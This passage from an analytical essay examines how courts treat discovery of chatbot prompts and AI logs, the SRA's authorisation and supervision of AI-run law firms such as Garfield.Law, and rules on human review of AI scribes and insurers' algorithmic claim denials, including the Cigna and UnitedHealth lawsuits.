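Rakoff announced his decision in court on 10 February and published his reasons a week later. Also on 10 February, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a litigant hand over records of her ChatGPT use. Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Gilbarco had demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, held that Warner could claim work-product protection for her own preparation and had not lost it by using ChatGPT, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and she had shown nothing to an opponent. He agreed with her that Gilbarco's theory would remove the protection from work done in almost any modern drafting software.

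*Warner* is weaker support than it looks. Patti's first reason for rejecting Gilbarco's request was that it came after the deadline, and his comments on AI were an alternative ground.

Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave a fuller explanation in March in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*. Archie Morgan, also without a lawyer, was suing his former employer for discrimination in Colorado. The judge distinguished *Heppner* in two ways. First, *Heppner* was a criminal case, and Rule 26(b)(3), which governs civil cases, expressly covers material that a party prepares. Second, Heppner had acted independently of his lawyers, which Morgan could not have done because he represented himself.

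She also took a different view of privacy policies, arguing that people can reasonably expect some privacy from a chatbot even when they know that a company stores what they type. Google has access to millions of people's emails, she noted, but few would conclude that every Gmail user has given up confidentiality.

This seems more convincing than Rakoff's reading. If a provider's right to disclose data were enough to end confidentiality, many ordinary emails between clients and lawyers could lose it too. The FBI found Heppner's documents in his home, and nothing in the opinion suggests that Anthropic had shown them to anyone. But his privilege claim would have failed even under a broader view of confidentiality, because Claude was not his lawyer.

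The protection is strongest when lawyers write the prompts themselves. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains that they attached examples of ChatGPT summarising the books accurately. OpenAI also wanted the unsuccessful tests, which could show how many attempts the accurate summaries had taken. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand over the prompts, outputs and account settings. Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025) says he reasoned that OpenAI could not repeat the tests without them.

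In August 2024 a district judge reversed that order. The prompts were opinion work product, which the judge called "virtually undiscoverable", because lawyers had devised them and they revealed the lawyers' thinking about how to test ChatGPT, as eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024) reports. The plaintiffs lost protection for the prompts behind the examples in their complaint but kept it for the rest, according to McGuireWoods (2024).

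State courts have begun to follow the same approach. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* (2026) describes two rulings from June. The Texas Business Court protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations in *Tate Group*, and a day later a New York court blocked subpoenas for a litigant's prompts, uploads and outputs in *Assini v. Hayward*. The Texas court also imposed some disclosure duties, according to *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026) by Duane Morris, a law firm that represented one of the parties.

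### Who typed, on whose instruction and under what terms

A lawyer's prompts for a civil lawsuit are fairly safe from disclosure, and so, on the rulings so far, are those of a person who represents himself in one. Protection is less certain for a client who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot without telling her. The text of Rule 26(b)(3) appears to cover his prompts in a federal civil case. But Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) notes that most of the protective rulings involved self-represented people or a state rule that expressly covers a party's own material. In a criminal case, the court may refuse to protect his prompts, as it did in Heppner's case.

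The lawyer's instruction would probably help such a client. It addresses the main objection to Heppner's work-product claim, and it might make the AI the lawyer's agent for privilege purposes, but Rakoff said only that this was arguable and did not have to decide it. An instruction also takes little effort to give, so if a lawyer tells every new client to discuss the case with a chatbot, judges may start asking how closely she directed the work.

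Terms of service matter most for privilege, which requires confidentiality. Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds AI Communications Are Not Protected By Privilege* contrasts the consumer terms in *Heppner* with those of legal products such as Harvey and CoCounsel, which bar providers from training on client data and limit its disclosure. Such terms support a claim of confidentiality. But a client using even the most secure program alone is not talking to a lawyer, and Gunderson Dettmer warns that the terms do not create privilege by themselves.

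Litigants often have to give each other confidential documents, and a protective order limits what the recipient may do with them. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell banned both sides from putting such documents into an AI system unless its provider's contract forbids training on them, restricts disclosure and allows deletion. She acknowledged that this rules out most free and cheap programs and so puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Morgan also had to name any AI system he had already used on V2X's confidential documents, because he could not show that the name would reveal his strategy.

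AI agents make it easier to break a protective order by accident, because a user may disclose a document just by giving the agent access to it. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports a ruling of 2 December against Alan Tillman, who was representing himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb. Tillman gave Codex, a desktop program linked to his ChatGPT account, access to Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, since the files stayed on his own drive, but he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report. The magistrate judge held that he had violated the protective order, which required him to certify safeguards in writing first.

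### Expert witnesses have less protection

Expert witnesses give opinions as evidence, so the other side is entitled to examine how they reached those opinions. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether this includes the experts' chatbot prompts.

The Conservation Law Foundation is suing over pollution rules at a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge ordered the Foundation in November to disclose her team's prompts by 18 December. He held that prompts used to select what an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions. But the Foundation had already told its opponents that nobody had saved the experimental prompts, and no complete record exists.

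A Nevada judge reached a different result in September, in *Villanueva v. Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department*. The plaintiff's expert, Tom Melton, had a 40-page ChatGPT log. According to Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026), he had used ChatGPT to summarise court decisions on excessive force, predict questions for his deposition and draft parts of his report. The judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over the summaries, partly because the log was the only place the defendants could look for invented citations. National Law Review's *An Expert’s AI History Is Not an Open Book* explains that she protected the deposition outline, the drafts and the prompts, which she compared to online search queries.

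The facts may account for some of the disagreement. If Oreskes's team had asked GPT-4o only for documents that made the defendants look bad, the defendants could hardly discover this from the documents it selected without also seeing the prompt. Melton's summaries are easier to check without his questions, because anyone can compare a summary with the decision. Still, the Nevada judge's comparison with search queries could apply to Oreskes too, so lawyers cannot count on other courts to follow either approach. It is safest to assume that the other side will read an expert's whole log.

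### Keeping the log or deleting it

Lawyers have a good reason to keep logs of their AI use, because a log can show that a lawyer reviewed and corrected the AI's output, as the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 requires. But the same log may also contain the lawyer's frank doubts about the case.

People who expect a lawsuit can seldom delete their chatbot logs. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains that American courts generally treat prompts and outputs like other electronic records, so a party with a duty to preserve evidence must keep the relevant ones, along with the account settings. The law firm advises companies to name AI programs when they tell staff what to keep, and to send lawsuit-related AI work through lawyers and approved systems. Brokers have even less freedom to delete logs, because their regulators require them to keep records even when no lawsuit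 is expected.

Deleting a chat may not get rid of it. Katten reports that in May 2025 a magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete.

Most of the specific advice on logs comes from law firms. Bar associations have started to discuss the subject. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026), for example, appeared in a Nevada county bar's journal, but a journal article carries less weight than a formal ethics opinion. Courts have sometimes asked for records that reveal much less than a full log. The *Morgan* order requires anyone who uses AI on confidential documents to keep written proof of the provider's contract terms, from which an opponent would learn nothing about strategy.

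Lawyers could use the same idea to prove that they checked the AI's work. For a civil lawsuit, a firm could keep the full log as work product and write a separate, short record that names the AI system, lists each case cited and states who read it and when. A judge could see the short record without learning what the lawyer thought of her chances. The duty to preserve evidence and work-product protection both begin roughly when someone expects a lawsuit, so the lawyer can try to withhold most of the exchanges she must keep.

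But a careless lawyer can fill in the short record without reading anything. In *Cork*, the chat records showed that the firm's explanation to the court was untrue, and a list of completed checks would probably have hidden this. A lawyer whose short record is questioned may need to produce the log to defend herself. Judging by *Tremblay*, she would then probably lose protection for the parts she relied on. A judge could limit the disclosure by reading the log privately first, as Patti did with two internal investigation reports that Gilbarco wanted to withhold. This takes court time, but it is probably the best way to check a lawyer's supervision without revealing her strategy to her opponent.

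The policy is less reliable for everyday legal advice. An American lawyer who uses AI to advise a shopkeeper on a lease does not usually expect a lawsuit, so she would have to rely on privilege to keep her log confidential. *Heppner* does not settle whether privilege covers a lawyer's own exchanges with an AI system, although the remark about agents suggests that it might if the system is confidential. If the shopkeeper later sues her over the advice, privilege will not normally help her, because it belongs to the client.

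## An AI-run law firm authorised in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which licenses law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small unpaid debts. Its software does almost the whole job, from the first reminder to the papers for a trial, whereas Feldman and the Pinsent Masons solicitors used AI for parts of their jobs and did the rest themselves. The SRA described Garfield.Law as the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised to provide regulated legal services.

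Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator, founded the firm with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Young got the idea from ChatGPT and from his brother-in-law, a self-employed plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because suing cost too much. The plumber thought many customers knew this and used it to get free work. Building and testing the software took two years, and SRA approval took eight months.

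The SRA asked whether an AI service could meet its existing rules, and how the firm would check its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Its announcement describes several limits on what the software does, though it is not clear which are formal conditions of the licence and which are Young's design choices.

### One unpaid invoice

Garfield handles unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. For example, a decorator owed £1,800 by a café could upload her invoice and contract to the firm. Garfield may later take other kinds of claim, since Young has suggested small housing disrepair claims as a next step. He expects people with larger cases to want human lawyers.

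The software checks whether her deadline to sue has passed, and looks up the café on the official companies register to see whether it can pay. Legal Futures says the software then advises her whether she has a claim, but Legal Era reports that the firm said on its website that it would not advise on the merits of a case. The firm may mean that it will tell her whether the deadline has passed but not whether she will probably win, a distinction many clients would miss.

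She can send a polite reminder for £2 or a letter before action, which warns the café that she will sue, for £7.50. The software prompts her to check the facts before the letter goes out, and it takes no step without her approval. She is the best person to check the facts, because she knows whether the café agreed to pay for a second coat of paint. But she cannot tell whether the letter is legally correct, so her approval cannot replace a solicitor's review before it is sent. Young was doing that review himself in the firm's first months. The letter also states that Garfield is an AI service, which is a simple trace rule.

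If the café replies that the paint is peeling, Garfield asks the decorator about it and drafts an answer. If the café still does not pay, the software can start a court claim. It can then apply for judgment by default if the café ignores the claim, or prepare her for trial if the café defends it. The trial papers include a skeleton argument, a written outline of her case.

Lawyers usually cite earlier cases in a skeleton argument, but Garfield cannot propose any. The SRA considers case law a high-risk area for language models. This restriction is a blunt way to prevent invented citations, but it suits small debts, because whether the café owes £1,800 depends mostly on the contract and the paint. It would not have prevented the error in *Cork*, where the AI invented a procedural rule. Garfield may avoid that error because, as Young describes it, it is part AI and part expert system (software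 that follows rules written by people). Garfield could still get a date wrong in a witness statement.

If the firm loses her claim through a mistake, she can complain to the SRA about the named solicitors, who are responsible for everything the system produces. She can also sue for negligence, and the insurance every regulated firm must carry should then cover her loss.

### Results after a year

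By June 2026 the firm had processed more than 600 claims, worth between £30 and £10,000 each, and recovered about £500,000, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). These are the firm's own figures, and they omit how many claims failed and how often a solicitor had to correct a document, which would be more useful for judging the software. Press reports from that time mention no complaints against the firm and no action by the SRA.

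Garfield also won its first trial, on 14 May 2026. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* describes how Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelancer, used Garfield to sue a hospitality business for unpaid fees. The business hired a solicitor and a barrister and brought a counterclaim. After three hours, the court awarded her £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. She had paid Garfield around £400.

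Garfield prepared the papers but hired a barrister, Dominic Li, to argue the case, so Young somewhat overstated the result when he called it the first trial an AI lawyer had won against human opposition. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* notes that the case depended on an oral agreement, and that Li called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise". Cook, a litigation solicitor, responded to the headlines by saying that no chatbot had won a case in England and that much of the work at this level is process-based. Legal Cheek's claim that no lawyer handled the pre-trial work also seems to conflict with Young's statement that a solicitor checks every document. Still, Li found the AI-drafted papers more than sufficient for the trial, and the other side had paid professionals to oppose them.

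A television test gives better evidence of quality, though only from a single case. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports that Channel 4 had Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepare the court documents for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know who had prepared each set, preferred the trainee's documents because they contained more information. She thought a judge would have to ask quite a few questions about Garfield's.

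The builder said he would still choose the AI, which is understandable given that the trainee charged nearly a quarter of the debt just to start the claim. For most people owed this little, the realistic alternatives to Garfield are writing the documents themselves or giving up, and a somewhat thin claim form is better than either.

Young argues that defendants also benefit, because they receive properly presented claims. That may be true of the few who get legal advice. He says that letters before action lead to payment or some other resolution 70% to 80% of the time, and defendants contest only about 2% to 5% of cases. So someone with legal training will rarely read Garfield's documents for the defendant, the way MacMull read Feldman's. A café owner who receives a demand for £1,800 when the contract says £1,500 may simply pay it. The solicitor's check therefore protects the people who receive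 the letters as well as the clients.

### How much one solicitor can check

Six hundred claims in about thirteen months is roughly eleven a week. One solicitor can read the documents for that many small debt claims, so the worry that he is responsible for more work than he can supervise is still mostly about the future.

At launch, Young was checking every document and planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. The SRA also described closer oversight as part of the launch phase. Some months later, Young was still checking each document before it went out, and he said he would recruit more solicitors if there were more than he could check. It is unclear whether he has since begun sampling.

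The prices will push him towards it. At the £225 an hour that the trainee's firm charged, the £7.50 price of a letter buys two minutes of a lawyer's time. Even if a solicitor costs Garfield a third of that, it buys six minutes, barely enough to compare the letter with the invoice and the contract. Claims that reach court bring in more money, because the firm then takes the fixed costs that the rules allow, but a firm that carefully checks every letter will probably lose money on the letters.

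Sampling might be reasonable for letters this simple, but it is harder to say when the firm has proved reliable enough to start. The SRA's announcement does not specify how many correct documents Garfield must produce first, or a minimum sample size. Utah, by contrast, has set up a staged review for AI that prescribes medicines.

### What *Mazur* allows

English law reserves "the conduct of litigation" for authorised people, such as solicitors. This covers formal steps like starting a claim and serving documents, and an unauthorised person who conducts litigation may be committing a crime. Staff who are not solicitors have long done much of the work in debt recovery firms, so it matters how far a solicitor can delegate these steps.

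Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* describes the leading case, which was also about a debt. A law firm pursued two former clients for unpaid fees through a second firm, where an employee named Peter Middleton started the proceedings although he was not authorised to conduct litigation. In September 2025 the High Court held that unauthorised employees could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Some firms reassigned work, and some staff lost their jobs or were demoted, according to Solicitors Journal's *Regulators join forces to enhance guidance*.

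Young said the ruling did not affect Garfield, because software is not a "person" under the Legal Services Act and because a solicitor checked each document anyway.

In March the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026). Sir Colin Birss, who had praised Garfield's technology in 2024, gave the main judgment. He held that unauthorised staff may perform any litigation task on a solicitor's behalf if the solicitor keeps responsibility for it and supervises them properly. The solicitor will need to approve some tasks beforehand. For routine work, regular meetings and checks on a sample of what the staff have done may be enough. The SRA had argued for a stricter rule, but accepted that a firm with rigorous controls could start some simple debt claims before a solicitor had seen the documents.

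This nearly describes Garfield after a move to sampling. *Mazur* concerned human staff, so a court would have to extend it to software. The court probably would, since the solicitor stays responsible in both cases.

The limit on delegation comes from Lady Justice Andrews, who agreed with Birss. She asked whether the unauthorised person is "in truth" acting on behalf of the solicitor. If a solicitor reads one claim in a hundred and has little idea how the software handles the rest, it is hard to say he is directing the litigation. A human clerk who took over like this would be committing an offence. Young argues that software cannot commit one because it is not a person, so the main threat would be SRA discipline against the solicitor. Young is probably right that software is not a person, but whether anybody is in control of the litigation is a separate question.

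He also pointed out that letters before action are not the conduct of litigation, which the Court of Appeal treated as common ground. He concluded that much of Garfield's work falls outside the regulatory framework. That conclusion goes too far for a licensed firm, because the SRA holds its named solicitors responsible for all the system's outputs, including a £2 reminder.

Birss left the details of supervision to the regulators, and the SRA rewrote its guidance in June. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that solicitors can now supervise through standard workflows if unusual matters are escalated to them and they keep oversight of how cases progress. They should record why they chose their supervision arrangements. Firms may use AI to help with supervision, but an authorised person must remain accountable. *SRA Tells Firms To Match Oversight To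 Risk After Mazur* (Taddia, 2026) reports that supervisors may need to be aware of every file in some cases.

A version of Garfield that sent a solicitor every disputed claim and a sample of the undisputed ones could plausibly meet this standard. The SRA's example of inadequate supervision is a solicitor with his own caseload who reviews the work of ten paralegals only every few months. Weekly reviews might have been acceptable, so the example doesn't set a maximum amount of work per solicitor.

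A fixed maximum would be crude anyway, because a disputed claim takes far longer to check than a reminder. But without one, the SRA needs another way to notice when a solicitor has fallen behind. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, found after *Mazur* that those regulators had a limited understanding of how supervision worked in practice. The SRA could ask AI-run firms to report how many documents each solicitor checked, how long the checks took and how many errors they found. Garfield's software already tracks the quality of its results, so reporting these figures should not be expensive.

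### The firms that followed

The SRA has since authorised other AI-driven firms that handle checking differently. LawFairy (2026) won approval in February for a service in which generative AI runs only the interface. Lawyers write and validate fixed rules, and the software applies them to questions such as whether someone meets a time limit. The software records the reasoning and prepares anything that needs judgment or negotiation for transfer to a traditional firm. This transfer is in effect a refusal rule. Lawyers can check the fixed rules once instead of checking every answer, but the approach works only where the law consists of clear tests.

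Conclusive Legal, which launched on 24 November, handles larger disputes and has a solicitor check everything before it leaves the firm. Its AI drafts from a set of trusted sources, which its founder said leaves "no room" for hallucinations (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026). That seems too confident, since a program can misread a real case. She also said that in one test the system found 151 of 152 problems planted in a document. The firm's prices start at £795 for a letter before action with a half-hour call, which leaves more time for checking than Garfield's prices do.

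The co-founder of Lina Law, which opened in Brussels and uses AI agents for most of its preparatory work, plans to apply for an English licence in 2027 (Hilborne, 2026, *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS*).

Some AI-based firms operate without a licence. *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026) describes one of them, Kyra Law, as not currently regulated. Kyra has taken on more than 150 clients since April, mostly young companies, and offered to handle one £1.5 million fundraising for £10,000 when other firms had quoted £30,000. It can do this without a licence because the Legal Services Act reserves only six kinds of legal work. Its co-founder says that nothing leaves the firm except through a qualified solicitor, and Garfield and Conclusive make much the same promise. But the SRA has not examined how Kyra keeps that promise, and the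 SRA's compulsory insurance rule covers only regulated firms.

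## What a doctor's sign-off certifies: AI-written notes, patient messages and insurance denials

Garfield's solicitor can check a letter against the invoice and the contract. But a doctor checking an AI-written note relies mostly on her memory of the appointment, and she may have seen ten more patients since.

AI-written notes come from ambient scribes, programs that listen while a doctor and patient talk and then draft the record the doctor would otherwise type. NHS England, which runs the public health service in England, first issued guidance on them in April 2025, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). Texas and California have passed laws on AI-written records and messages, and California also regulates the software health insurers use when deciding whether to pay for care. All these rules depend on a licensed person reviewing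 the AI's work, but they leave the definition of a review fairly open.

### From the recording to the signed note

Suppose a patient says that she has had headaches for a month and that her sister thinks they might be migraines. The scribe records and transcribes the conversation, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note. Some products also add diagnosis codes, draft a referral letter or suggest a follow-up. The doctor reads, corrects and approves the note, and the software files it in the patient's record.

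The note can go wrong before the doctor sees it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025, version 2) warns that transcription may be less accurate when people speak quickly, use complex medical terms, or have certain accents or speech disorders. The model can also misread a correct transcript, for example by recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. That kind of error would turn the sister's guess into a history of migraine. The note may also leave out that the headaches get worse when the patient lies down.

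NHS England gives no error rates itself, but tells hospitals and practices to ask suppliers for them and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Its national registry of suppliers offers limited reassurance, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England does only a preliminary check that their submissions are complete.

Whether Britain regulates software as a medical device depends partly on how easily a user can check its work. NHS England says a program that only transcribes is probably not a medical device, because a qualified user can easily verify a transcript. A program that summarises probably is a medical device, and its maker must register it with the medicines regulator.

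### Deleting the recording

NHS England added guidance on patient data in April 2026. Doctors do not need explicit consent to use an AI scribe in a patient's own care, but they must tell the patient at the start of the appointment that they are using one (Digital Health, *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, 2026). If the patient objects, the doctor must write the note herself.

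NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires the doctor to check every note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review" and correct any errors before the note enters the record. The timing requirement is sensible because memory fades. A doctor who approves thirty notes at the end of the day will struggle to recall which patient said what.

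Once the doctor has signed off the note as accurate, the practice may delete the recording and the transcript. This protects patients' privacy, and few patients want a company to store recordings of them describing their symptoms. But deletion also destroys the best evidence of whether the doctor read the note properly. If a patient later insists that they mentioned a penicillin allergy, the surviving record shows only that the doctor approved a note that doesn't mention it.

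It also weakens the audits that NHS England wants. An auditor who has only the note can find a contradiction in it but can't tell whether it omits an allergy the patient mentioned. The guidance lets practices keep recordings longer to monitor the scribe's safety and accuracy, so a practice could keep a random one in fifty recordings for a month, tell patients that it does this, and have a second clinician compare those recordings with the signed notes. The comparison would measure the scribe's errors and the doctors' checking together.

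### How Texas reworded the duty to review

As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* would have required practitioners to check AI-generated information for accuracy before entering it in a patient's record. A later version would have required them to ensure that records created with AI were accurate. The final text, in force since September 2025, requires them to review such records in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

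The softer wording is defensible, because a duty to ensure accuracy might have made a careful doctor liable for every error she missed. But the final text also drops the requirement to check the information before it enters the record. Unless the Board's standards restore that requirement, a doctor in Texas could perhaps review the note after a colleague has acted on it.

The law also covers only practitioners who use AI "for diagnostic purposes", so it may not apply to a doctor whose AI scribe only writes up the conversation. A false diagnosis in a note can still do as much harm as one from a diagnostic tool. Negligent violations carry a penalty of up to $5,000 and deliberate ones up to $25,000, and licensing agencies can discipline those who break the law three times.

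Texas doctors who use AI for diagnosis must review the records and tell their patients. A wider disclosure duty, which also covers AI used in treatment, took effect in January 2026, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*.

### California's notice and the exemption from it

California lets clinics either disclose that AI wrote a patient message or have a provider review it. Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must state that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. A letter or email must carry the notice at the top, and a chat must display it throughout. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed".

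The exemption has some logic, since the notice warns patients that a qualified person may not have reviewed the message, and they need that warning less if someone has. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to pay for review, because most would presumably rather not open a message about a blood test by saying that AI wrote it. An amendment in the summer of 2024 added the exemption, or at least made it explicit, according to the Medical Board of California (2024).

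The law does not define "read and reviewed" or require a record of the review. The reviewer need not be the patient's own doctor, or a doctor at all, so the cheapest way to remove the notice is to have a nurse click "approve". A nurse with 200 drafts would need three hours and twenty minutes to read each for a minute, but only about seventeen minutes to glance at each for five seconds, and the patients would receive identical messages either way.

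A glance at the draft may leave a patient worse off than no review, because she no longer gets the notice that would have prompted her to question a strange instruction. The Medical Board can discipline a doctor who breaks the rule, but it would struggle to prove that no review took place unless the clinic's software logged how long each draft was open.

NHS England seems to have a better approach to letters. It suggests a closing line saying that an AI scribe helped write the letter and that a professional has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. The line is only good practice and cannot make anyone read more carefully. But it discloses the scribe's help even when a professional has reviewed the letter, so a clinic gains nothing by pretending to review.

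### How an insurer screens a claim

A note also affects whether an insurer pays. American health insurers generally cover only medically necessary care, and they check this before treatment (prior authorisation), during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility, or after the bill arrives.

Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to approve a steroid injection for back pain, and the plan requires the patient to try six weeks of physiotherapy first. Software checks the request and the records against that requirement. If they meet it, the insurer can approve the injection quickly. Otherwise, the request usually goes to a nurse or another clinician and then to the insurer's doctor, who may refuse it. If the patient did the physiotherapy but an AI scribe left it out of the note, the request could be refused by mistake. A doctor who only confirms the software's result will miss the error, but one who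 reads the whole file might find an old physiotherapy bill.

*SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is necessary. The bill appears to let software approve requests, although an approval is arguably a decision about necessity too.

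The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) sets out the remaining requirements. The software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. An audit rule requires insurers to let the Department inspect the software and to periodically review its performance and outcomes themselves.

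SB 1120 names who must decide but not how. A doctor who accepts every denial that the software suggests has formally made each decision.

### Twenty-four thousand signatures a day

A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna concerns formal decisions of this kind. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a system called PxDx. The complaint alleges that they denied claims in batches at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

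A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each claim could sign 24,000 in an eight-hour day. At one minute each she could sign 480, and at ten minutes, 48. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so at that speed her signature certifies only that she trusts the software.

That trust could be reasonable for some claims. If a policy covers a blood test for three named conditions and the claim lists a fourth, reading the file may not change the decision. It would then make more sense for a doctor to check the rule thoroughly once, as LawFairy's lawyers do with their legal tests, than to sign thousands of results. The insurer should also admit that software makes the decision. In California, SB 1120 would forbid software from making it if it concerned medical necessity.

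Insurers can afford to have a doctor spend ten minutes on each claim that needs judgment. Private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, according to the newsletter. Spending ten minutes on each denial would take about 530,000 hours, or roughly 300 full-time doctors nationwide. The real number would be higher because doctors also review requests they end up approving, but the industry is large enough to pay for them.

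The Cigna case has not reached trial. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### UnitedHealth's promise that physicians decide

The case against UnitedHealth involves slower decisions and a more sophisticated program. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are the private version of Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Its subsidiary naviHealth built the program, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility by comparing her with about six million earlier patients.

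Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about nineteen days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients allege that the nH Predict algorithm made such decisions in place of doctors. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

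UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's answer. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly people such as nurses and physiotherapists, may approve care but may not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a stay is still necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training in these reviews. The company says the directors decide each case individually on Medicare's criteria and never rely on nH Predict to deny care. Coordinators use the program to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review the stay.

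Both accounts could be largely true. If coordinators face discipline for long stays, they have a reason to refer a patient to a physician as soon as her predicted days run out. The physician may read the file conscientiously, but he gets it on a date based on the program's prediction, from a colleague who needs the patient to leave. A rule that only a physician may deny care does not address that pressure.

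The most widely circulated figure for nH Predict, a 90% error rate, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the share of all denials that were wrong. Only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint, which is the source of both figures. At those rates, 10,000 denials produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% rate may not apply to the rest.

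Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers are more informative. In 2023, patients appealed about 12% of prior authorisation denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed nearly a tenth of these denials overall. Some appeals probably succeed because a doctor sends in a missing document, but a tenth is still a high reversal rate for decisions that a physician supposedly reviewed.

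In February 2025 Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The dismissals suggest that state laws such as SB 1120 may not help people in Medicare Advantage plans much.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, how UnitedHealth's internal AI board oversaw it, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care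 more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This suggests that they contributed to the increase, although stricter human reviewers could also explain it.

No court has decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, and the court had yet to decide on a class action, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. If the patients win, insurers that promise decisions by physicians will have to show what the physicians did or reword the promise.

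### Medicare's own trial of AI screening

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the agency that runs Medicare began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies use AI to help screen requests for services that the agency considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

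The agency has reason to worry about waste. Average Medicare spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. The agency answers critics much as UnitedHealth does, saying that AI does not make the final decision and that a licensed clinician must recommend every refusal to pay.

But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, the agency's own actuary warned that they had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible" and could keep up to 25% of the savings. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this helps less if few patients appeal. If patients appealed only 12% of denials, as in Medicare Advantage, a company that wrongly denied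 100 requests and lost every appeal would still be paid for 88.

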